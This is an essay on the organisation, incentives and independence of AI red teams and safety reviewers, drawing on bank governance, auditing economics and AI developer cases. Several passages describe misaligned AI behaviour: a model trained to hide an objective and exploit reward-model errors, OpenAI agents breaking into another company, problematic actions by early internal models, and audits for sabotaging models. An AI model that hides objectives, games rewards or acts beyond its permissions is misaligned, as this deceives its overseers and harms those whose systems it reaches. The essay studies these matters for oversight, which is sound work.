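OpenAI puts a committee between its testers and its chief executive. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company reviews the evidence on what a model can do and whether the safeguards suffice, then recommends a course of action. The chief executive appoints the group's members, and he or someone he designates makes the final decision, which may go against the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

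The group is a review body, not a red team. Testers provide the evidence, and the group decides what to conclude from it. If the group adopts a finding, it reaches the chief executive with the backing of several senior people, which a lone tester could not provide. If the group is unconvinced, he may see only a line about the finding in an appendix. Because he chooses the members, the group's independence from him also depends on their willingness to displease him.

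Google separates the tests that guide development from those that inform the release decision. Its 2024 technical report on the Gemini 1.5 models describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs at the end of major stages of training. The group withholds its test data from the developers and shares only general lessons, so that the developers cannot train the model to pass. The results go to governance bodies such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. In 2025 DeepMind's chief operating officer was one of the council's two chairs, so the council is part of management.

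Microsoft's AI red team serves many product groups, which keeps it out of any single product's chain of command. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send their assessment of the company's most capable models, with a recommendation, to the executives responsible for AI governance. Those executives or their delegates decide on deployment. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, describes a leadership team that can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards after a review by specialists from several fields.

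All these documents give more detail about who decides than about who can put pressure on the red teams. An outsider could use them to place most of the committees on an organisation chart, but not the red teams. None of the documents identifies the manager who appraises the head of the red team or can cut its budget, or specifies whether the decision-maker reads the red team's own report or someone else's summary.

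### Evidence from banks and internal audit

No study has compared AI developers whose red teams report to different people, but banks are a rough substitute. Chief risk officers, who watch for dangerous lending and trading, report to the board at some banks and to the chief executive at others, and the financial crisis hit all these banks at about the same time.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid compared the share returns and return on equity of US banks in 2007 and 2008, controlling for board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, which mostly meant that they lost less. More conventional marks of good governance, such as an independent board, generally had no clear association with performance,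 and some were linked to worse results.

The finding supports a direct line to the board, but it cannot show that the reporting line caused the difference in results, because nobody assigned banks to one arrangement or the other. A cautious board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case its bank would have survived the crisis just as well with a different reporting line. Shareholders' losses are also an imperfect measure for judging AI releases, since a developer could release a dangerous model and see its share price rise.

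In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli followed just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index measured whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also measured how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

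Data on the same companies over many years make it easier to rule out fixed differences between cautious banks and reckless ones, but a new chief executive could still have strengthened the risk department and cut back on risky loans in the same year. A bigger problem for the question of placement is that the index measures the risk officer's standing and the board's attention, with little about the reporting line itself. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is hard to ignore, whoever appraises her. The head of an AI red team may sit several levels further down, and changing his reporting line would give him access to the board but not that standing.

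An experiment on internal auditors complicates the case for having the red team report to the board. In *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked experienced internal auditors to rate the risk of fraud in a case. Some reported to the board's audit committee and others to management. Those reporting to the committee felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk, and they rated the risk lower. Regulators and professional bodies had favoured reporting to the committee because they expected the opposite effect.

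A plausible explanation is that managers can treat a high rating as a problem to discuss, while a high rating sent to directors resembles a complaint about the managers, who will hear of it and still work alongside the auditor. However, the company in the experiment was fictitious, so nobody's job was at risk, and the auditors might have rated a real case differently. A lower rating is also not necessarily less accurate, since auditors who report to management may exaggerate.

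The bank studies and the experiment can both be right, because a line to the board may give written warnings more force while making people more careful about what they write. If so, a developer should send the red team's comments to the board automatically with every report. Red teamers would then be doing their job, rather than making an accusation by choosing to write to the directors. Anthropic's procedure does this, although the comments arrive late. Letting managers read and answer the criticism first would lower the tension further, as long as they cannot change it.

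### Early and late involvement

The earlier a red team finds a fault, the easier it usually is to fix. While engineers are still collecting examples for the filter, they can add Welsh ones in an afternoon. A week before launch, they must retrain the filter and repeat the tests, so the red teamer who raised the problem causes a delay.

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage shows how long a thorough examination can take. Bowman (2025) recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that most of the effort went into finding out how the company actually worked, including who would see it if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and whether anyone would get an alert at night. To find out, the team had to talk to hundreds of people. In the process, they found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. The report's argument turned out to depend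 on those permissions for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe it analysed.

Attacking the finished model might never have revealed that problem, which would have been useful to know about before the release. Claude Opus 4, the report's main subject, came out in May 2025, and Anthropic published the report at the end of October, after about six months' work. Bowman thought that later reports could be much faster and advised other developers to start very early. By the time the report came out, the original plan for the argument had also failed. The authors had hoped to show separately that the model was unable to cause a catastrophe, that it was not inclined to, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None of the three arguments was strong enough on its own for a real model in a real company, so the authors replaced them with dozens of smaller claims. A critic who joins while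 the authors are still choosing the structure can save them months.

The drawback of joining early is that the critic becomes one of the designers. A red teamer who suggested the filter's threshold in January will find it hard to call it inadequate in June, even if she is honest, because she has heard all the reasons for it and supplied some of them herself. During the pilot, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team checked the authors' facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. But it also took part in the revisions, so its final endorsement covered a text that its own comments had shaped.

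Bowman and colleagues limited this problem by leaving some disagreements unresolved. They explained that they did not accept every concern in the reviews and chose to publish instead of waiting for consensus. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger signed the internal review, so readers can see where the critics and the authors disagreed. Continuing the review until everyone agreed would have hidden those disagreements, and the more tired side might have given in.

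Reviewers who are consulted late keep more distance from the developers but have less time. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it arranged a 24-hour alignment review before giving an early version to staff widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reports some problematic actions by early internal versions, as well as problems in the company's safety processes that it found after using the model internally. The chance to catch a model that would immediately damage the company's systems is worth a day's delay, but a day is too short to find out how a model behaves over weeks of ordinary work.

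Strict deadlines can also make the work worse. The original policy required Anthropic to test its models at least every three months. The company found that this led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests. Counting such a delay as a failure encourages reviewers to submit weaker results on time.

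A red team can also review a decision after the fact. If Anthropic gives its staff a powerful new model between two risk reports, the next report has to discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Such a review delays nothing, so nobody has a commercial reason to rush it, and reviewers can consider what the model has done since. But it cannot prevent harm that happens before the review, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the review is finished. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR noted that this criticism applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the more capable Mythos Preview that Anthropic had by then.

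AI reviewers could make it easier to review a release both early and late. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misaligned models, with access to much of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and source code. The review took 24 minutes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. It found the section honest and broadly accurate, except that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported. That passage concerned a mechanism for excluding data, which had failed several times for a collection of alignment research. At that speed, a developer could have every draft reviewed. The drawback in this case is that the section was about whether models like the reviewer can be trusted. False reassurance could mislead the developer, while a false criticism only takes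 some time to check, so the faults the review lists are more useful than its overall verdict.

### An early team and a separate final reviewer

One proposal is to divide the work between an early red team and a separate reviewer. The red team would work alongside the engineers, attack the model as it develops and help fix the flaws it finds. The reviewer, who would have no part in the design, would examine the result before the release decision. Google's separate assurance evaluations apply a similar division to tests of a model, though not necessarily to criticism of the argument that the model is safe.

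The benefit of adding a final reviewer depends on how often the reviewer misses the same faults as the early team. Suppose a model and its safety case contain 100 faults, and the early team finds 70. A reviewer who would find half of the 100 on their own would catch about 15 of the remaining 30 if the two groups' mistakes were unrelated. But groups that learned the same methods and read the same documents tend to miss the same faults. If their errors are strongly correlated, the reviewer might catch only three of the 30. A developer that hires two similar groups therefore pays for both but gets little more protection than one would provide.

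Using two groups has other drawbacks. People who can do this work are scarce, and a final reviewer who starts from nothing may need weeks to learn what the early team already knows. Each group may also be less careful because it relies on the other. The early team can leave a doubtful point for the final review, and the final reviewer can assume that basic problems were raised months ago. The final reviewer's findings still cause delays, though there should be fewer if the early team has done its job.

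A developer can reduce some of these drawbacks by having the final reviewer read the design documents and test results as they appear but give no advice until the draft is finished. She would then know the system by the final review but have no decisions of her own to defend. The early team should give her a written list of its unresolved doubts, which she would open only after writing her own. If she read it first, she would probably spend her time on the places where her colleagues had already looked.

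Smaller developers may be unable to afford two groups, but they can divide the test material instead. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team builds deliberately misaligned models, called model organisms, to test safety techniques. If engineers adjust a technique until it works on these models, success no longer shows that it would work on a model that became misaligned by itself. When the team started, it took responsibility for deciding when colleagues could safely practise on a model organism, and it expected to hold back others for a proper test. The same red teamers can then help early and still have an unfamiliar test to use at the end. Holding back material helps less when red teamers criticise an argument, because someone who helped to build the argument cannot review it as a newcomer would.

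Two groups are therefore most worth the expense when the case for release is new or when an error in it could be catastrophic. For a minor update that relies on an argument reviewers have already examined, one team with some held-back tests is probably enough. Either way, the final reviewer needs a guaranteed minimum amount of time. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, but its policy sets no minimum period for internal feedback. In a hurried release, staff reviewers could be consulted before the decision but have only an afternoon to prepare their comments.

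## What red teamers gain and lose by reporting problems

A red teamer who has an afternoon to read a risk report may spot a weak claim near the end. She can write that the conclusion does not follow, which might delay the launch, or suggest that the point could use more detail, which will not. Her choice depends on her conscience and on what she is likely to lose with each wording.

### What a red teamer has at stake

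Red teamers have an incentive to stay silent about problems when the manager who decides their pay and promotion wants the launch to go ahead. A developer can reverse this incentive by rewarding confirmed findings, as bug bounties do for outsiders. But such rewards favour faults that are easy to prove. A red teamer could earn more by reporting ten minor jailbreaks than by spending a month investigating a suspicion that the whole safety argument is wrong.

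Owning company shares gives red teamers a reason to support a launch, which usually raises the shares' value, and a reason to prevent a disaster, which would destroy much of it. But the gain from a launch is likely and comes soon, while a disaster is remote and would mostly harm people who own no shares. Shares can also discourage staff from speaking after they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Another former researcher, Todor Markov, later stated in an affidavit that departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep equity they had already earned (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI employees say Sam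 Altman misled them*).

Concern for their standing with colleagues mostly discourages red teamers from reporting problems, because they work every day with the people whose launch they would delay. It helps if the other members of the red team admire those who find problems. Professional reputation encourages reporting if people outside the company, or at least outside the project, can eventually find out who was right. Red teamers with rare skills also have some bargaining power. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies worry about their staff coming to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. However, it is hard for a red teamer to threaten to resign more than once, and resigning ends their access.

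Belief in the work can make a red teamer more or less likely to report a problem. Someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe may report a fault whatever the consequences for her. But if she also believes that her employer is more careful than its rivals, she may think that delaying its release would make the world less safe, and decide that a doubtful finding doesn't justify the delay.

### Three economic models

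Economists have modeled how such incentives affect what people report. Three of these models are particularly relevant to red teams, but each depends on an assumption that holds at only some AI companies.

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) is about employees whose work can't be measured objectively. A manager asks an employee to investigate something and judges how hard she worked by comparing her answer with his own impression. Because the employee has some idea of what he thinks, her best strategy is to report a mixture of what she found and what she expects him to believe. For example, if her tests suggest a 40% chance that a filter will fail, and she suspects that the head of safety would put it at 5%, she might report 20%.

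In this model, the manager wants the truth and nobody is vain or vindictive, but he can check the employee's answer only against his own opinion. Stronger rewards make her work harder, but they also make her move her answer toward what she thinks he believes, so a firm that needs honest answers may do better with weak rewards or a flat salary. The main assumption is that the manager has nothing better than his own opinion to judge her answer by when he decides her pay. This fits criticism of a safety argument reasonably well, but it fits jailbreaking less well, because anyone can try the prompt and see whether it works.

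In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée consider a company's owner who wants to know whether a manager is performing well. An internal auditor has good information, but the manager can share the benefits of a false report with the auditor. An external auditor will not collude, but costs more and knows less. The owner can rely on the internal auditor and send the external one to check some cases, with a penalty if the two disagree. If a false report is worth $10,000 to the internal auditor and the penalty is $50,000, collusion stops paying once the owner checks more than one case in five.

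The model assumes that the external auditor is honest, but the personal and business ties between AI developers and their evaluators are a reason to doubt that. Collusion inside a developer would also seldom involve cash. A generous performance review or a place on the next interesting project can serve as the reward, without either side having to mention a deal.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why it can help to pay someone to argue only one side. Suppose a board will release a model with extra restrictions unless it hears a good reason to drop them or to cancel the release. The board cannot observe how hard an investigator works, so it bases her reward on its decision. If she finds strong arguments both for and against release, they cancel out and the board keeps its original plan, as it would if she had found nothing. She may therefore lose the reward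 for her first argument by finding the second. The board can avoid this problem by assigning each side to a different investigator and rewarding each only when the decision goes their way. It then gets more evidence for the same money.

In this model, advocates can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Hiding evidence does limited damage when an opponent is looking for it too. A developer already has plenty of people arguing for release, so the red team's role is to argue against it. But its members must gain from winning that argument. If they hold the same shares as the product team, both sides profit from a launch. The decision-maker also has to remember that a red team working this way has no duty to mention evidence in the AI model's favour.

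On pay, Prendergast's model seems to conflict with Dewatripont and Tirole's, because it implies muted rewards while theirs implies strong rewards for arguing one side. The difference comes from who judges the work. A red teamer who depends on the opinion of the person she is criticising will soften her findings, so someone else should decide her reward. Even then, a bonus for every cancelled release would be risky, because a critic of a safety argument can make exaggerated claims that are hard to disprove. A secure salary, with recognition for findings that other people later confirm, draws on both models.

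### A numerical example

Suppose a red teamer has found a fault in a filter. Reporting it will delay the launch and cost her $20,000 in lost bonus and slower promotion. If she stays silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody will later discover the fault and learn that she knew. She would then lose her job and her reputation, which she values at $100,000.

Suppose a red teamer would lose $20,000 by reporting a fault, and $100,000 if she stayed silent and the company found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost of silence is $10,000, so reporting leaves her $10,000 worse off. If the company has outsiders re-test a sample of her work and this raises the chance to 30%, the expected cost of silence is $30,000, and reporting leaves her $10,000 better off. The break-even point is a 20% chance of discovery. A $10,000 reward for reporting confirmed faults would lower it to 10%.

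Owning shares in the company may give a red teamer little reason either to report a fault or to keep quiet about it. Suppose her shares are worth $500,000, and delaying the release to fix the fault would reduce their value by 2%, or $10,000. If the fault isn't fixed, there is a 4% chance of an accident that halves their value, which is also an expected loss of $10,000. But if the accident would do $100 million of harm to other people, they face an expected loss of $4 million, which she would not bear.

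These calculations apply only after the red teamer has found a fault. If the company punishes people only for hiding faults they knew about, she can protect herself by not looking very hard. A re-test therefore has to catch faults she missed as well as faults she concealed. The company also has to be lenient about honest misses, or few people will want the job.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

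The best experimental evidence that incentives change what reviewers report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Ordinarily, each plant chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

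Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent technical staff returned to the plants and repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the repeated ones also earned more.

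Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without making the plant look implausibly clean. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

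Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone would check their work, not from hiring more honest people.

The plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which risked the most from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations.

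The experiment shows only the combined effect of the changes, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. The higher fee may also have mattered, since an auditor who cannot afford to take a proper measurement has to make one up. The accuracy bonus came a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also had time to learn that the re-checks were real. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the treated plants were cleaner or better run to begin with.

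The auditors in Gujarat worked for outside firms, so the experiment is direct evidence about outside evaluators and only indirect evidence about employees. It addresses a worry about AI evaluators that the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised with CNBC, which is that they may wonder whether they will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. An employee depends on one employer and cannot easily find another, so the pressure on her could be stronger. But she does not have to win the work again each year against competitors who offer a more favourable result.

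Re-checking is also harder in AI, because two competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a safety argument is sound, whereas a second technician can repeat a measurement at the same chimney. A developer could still adopt many of the same measures. It could choose each model's red teamers at random, move their budget out of the product side, and have someone else repeat a random sample of the tests that found nothing wrong. Repeating tests would work best for jailbreaks and capability tests, where the two results can be compared.

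### Interviews with red teamers in China

Evidence about AI red teamers themselves is much weaker, but it suggests what the pressure is like. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They recruited participants through social networks and then through referrals from earlier participants. The interviews were online, and the main ones averaged 46 minutes. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

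Most participants were brought in late. Eleven described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described it as happening just before public release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive rework. One participant, who worked for a firm that supplies red teaming to other companies, recalled that his boss suggested at the start of a test that they not be too harsh, and by the fifth day was hinting that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to save trouble later.

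Another contract red teamer tested a weather prediction system. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The people in charge had at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and considered using them in social media promotion. When the team showed that the flaw was in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not repair it, the people in charge were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A woman who tested a virtual fitting room for clothes and make-up described milder friction. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

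Ren and colleagues call this pattern organisational resistance and distinguish it from two others. In the first, inertia, a red team finds little because of how it works. One participant thought that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model would look for faults where the developers expected them. Another's manager told him to avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. In the second, "mediocracy", a company accepts the findings but fixes only enough to avoid trouble. An employee at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst offender and the safest company would give customers a poorer service.

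The red teamers often had little standing to resist any of this. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. In another case, the whole team was four part-time interns. Some of the work was also distressing. One participant said that managers had gradually moved women onto checking AI-generated pornography after men complained or left, and another said that employees had to look after their own mental health. Red teamers in that position have reasons to leave or stop caring that are unrelated to any particular launch.

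The study is a poor guide to how often these things happen. Only five of the 17 participants are listed as internal red teamers. The others were three engineers who also did red teaming, five university researchers, two people who worked for contractors, one product manager and one outside expert. Both accounts of bosses or clients wanting the defenders to win came from the two people at contractors, whose employers needed to please a customer. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to take part, and no manager gave their own account of the events described. Many of the systems were consumer products or chatbots that had to avoid lists of banned words, so the stakes and rules differed from those for a leading developer's newest model.

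Some of the paper's numbers also disagree. It reports 17 interviews, but elsewhere refers to "the 15 red teamers we interviewed", and its breakdown by employer adds up to 15. It gives the participants' ages as 20 to 35, but its table includes a 19-year-old. The summaries probably leave out the first two interviews, which were pilots the researchers used to refine their questions. Without those two, the employer counts, age range and average age of 26 all match the table. This doesn't explain why the table puts one participant in a team of 50 when he describes a team of four, though that may be a smaller group within it. None of this undermines the quotations, but the summaries probably cover only three of the five internal red teamers, because the other two were in the pilot interviews.

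### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, did work similar to a red team's. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, Balesni also worked on alignment evaluations, and Wang co-led the company's programme of safety cases. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation.

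*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI came to fire three researchers. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had brought in to help with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

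OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, and wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their contact with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

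The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once had access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also said that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

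Some evidence favours OpenAI. All three researchers had publicly criticised the company or the pace of AI development while they worked there. thezvi records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had posted that he was glad to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition to slow AI development, so if the company were punishing dissent as such, it would have had many other targets.

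Other evidence favours the researchers. OpenAI has not publicly identified any document or secret that they mishandled, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. The company had also fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims he was really fired for sending the board a security warning.

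Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak described disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. When many employees break a rule, a company that enforces it can choose whom to investigate, and a critic who has broken it is easy to dismiss. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened at OpenAI without knowing what the investigation found and how the company treated others who did the same things.

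A red teamer who stays at the company has to guess the risk herself. Suppose the red teamer in the numerical example believes that pressing her finding, perhaps by discussing it with an outside evaluator, carries a 5% chance of dismissal, which would cost her $500,000 in lost pay and shares. That adds $25,000 to the cost of reporting, so she now gains from reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 45%, up from 20%. Her estimate may be far too high, but it still affects her decision. With clear written rules on contact with outsiders, she could lower her risk by following them. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such rules in their letter.

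They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Under one of these agreements, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives employees less reason to mention undocumented problems, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

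### Promises and laws that protect staff

Developers can make reporting less risky by promising anonymity, forbidding retaliation and limiting non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise the company. Anthropic's policy does all three, and it allows staff to reveal the existence of any non-disparagement clause in their agreements. Staff can choose among several recipients for a report, including at least one executive who does not work under the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also commits to investigate promptly, update the board quarterly on all reports, substantiated or not, and notify the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a serious safety risk.

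Anonymity protects red teamers less than it protects most employees. If only three people have read a section of the risk report closely, the officer can probably guess which of them complained about it. A ban on retaliation is easier to enforce against a dismissal than against a dull assignment or a slightly smaller bonus, but even a dismissal can be hard to contest. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and it would be very difficult for her to prove that she lost her job for objecting.

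A contract clause can discourage criticism even if no court would enforce it. In October 2026, some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain discovered that their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. British law voids any term that prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. But one employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could still intimidate people, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and for new hires the clause now ends when they leave. Google did not amend existing contracts, so a cautious researcher may still have to spend thousands of pounds on legal advice before issuing a public warning.

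Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Releasing a model on the basis of a weak safety argument may be legal, so a red teamer who reports it may not be protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public, and it would cover contractors as well as employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

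California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most red teamers who work on severe risks, but it may not cover colleagues who give them information, such as an engineer who tells them that a filter has stopped working.

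Little is known about how often staff use these protections or what happens when they do. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish the number of reports. The public cases are discouraging. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who left Google DeepMind in October, said he had complained about the lifetime clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to meet the release dates, according to a letter from 20 members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

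These cases are not a fair sample, because when a company quietly fixes a problem after an internal report, nobody has a reason to go to the press. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual summaries of the reports received under the state's law, which will help a little. But a low number of reports could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to raise them. Developers could find out which by having someone outside the company run an anonymous survey asking red teamers whether they had held back or softened a finding in the past year.

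## What employed and outside reviewers can each find

Even a red teamer who is willing to report every fault can report only the ones she notices, and what she notices depends on the evidence she can see and the assumptions she thinks to question. Employees usually see more of the evidence and understand it sooner, but they may share their colleagues' assumptions. Outside evaluators bring habits and suspicions formed elsewhere, but they normally see much less of the evidence.

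Suppose a filter fails in Welsh. An employee who knows that its training examples were nearly all in English may not see a problem, because everyone at the company believes that attackers write in English. An outsider who has seen another developer's filter fail in a minor language might try Welsh early on, but without the training examples she can't tell whether she has found one gap or many.

### Access and independence

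Most reviewers have either access or independence but not both, so people often confuse a lack of one with a lack of the other. One way to tell them apart is to ask why a particular fault is missing from a reviewer's report. If she would have found it with a document that the developer withheld, the problem was access. If she read the document and accepted its mistaken premise because she had always worked with people who believed it, she lacked independence of mind. If she saw the fault and left it out, the likely cause is pressure on her pay and career.

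Suppose a reviewer finds a fault only if she sees the evidence for it and questions that evidence. If an employee sees the evidence for 90% of the faults and questions 40% of what she sees, she finds 36% of them. If an outsider sees the evidence for only 30% but questions 80% of it, she finds 24%. A developer that compared these totals would conclude that employees make better reviewers, but the outsider would find 72% if she had the employee's access, because she is twice as likely to question the evidence she sees.

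These percentages are invented, and the last one is too high for the outsider. An outsider who receives thousands of internal documents may have time to understand only half of them, which would lower her figure to 36%, the same as the employee's. Access therefore helps little unless she also has time and people to explain the material.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on this subject varied what the reviewers could see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective it would not readily reveal. They gave the model fake documents describing errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also taught it to exploit those errors to get a high score, even when the result was worse for the user.

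Four other teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how the trainers had produced it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not discover it.

All four teams of investigators were separated from the trainers in the same way, which protected them from the trainers' assumptions about where to look. The known difference between the successful teams and the unsuccessful one was access. If the unsuccessful team had come from an outside evaluator and the others from the developer's staff, the result would have wrongly suggested that employees were better reviewers.

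The evidence is limited even on the effect of access. Only one team had the restricted version, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams got both the training data and the model's internals, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The training data probably made the task much easier, since it contained the fake documents.

Anthropic later cited the exercise, along with a second one that used automated auditors, as evidence that its alignment audits work. These audits look for signs that a model is misaligned. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors could catch behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, and thought the results revealed little about rarer or more sophisticated misalignment. It also pointed out that both exercises studied a model trained on the same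 kind of fake documents, so the second success adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

In January 2026 Anthropic published a test that was closer to a real release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examined whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would detect a model that was trying to damage the company.

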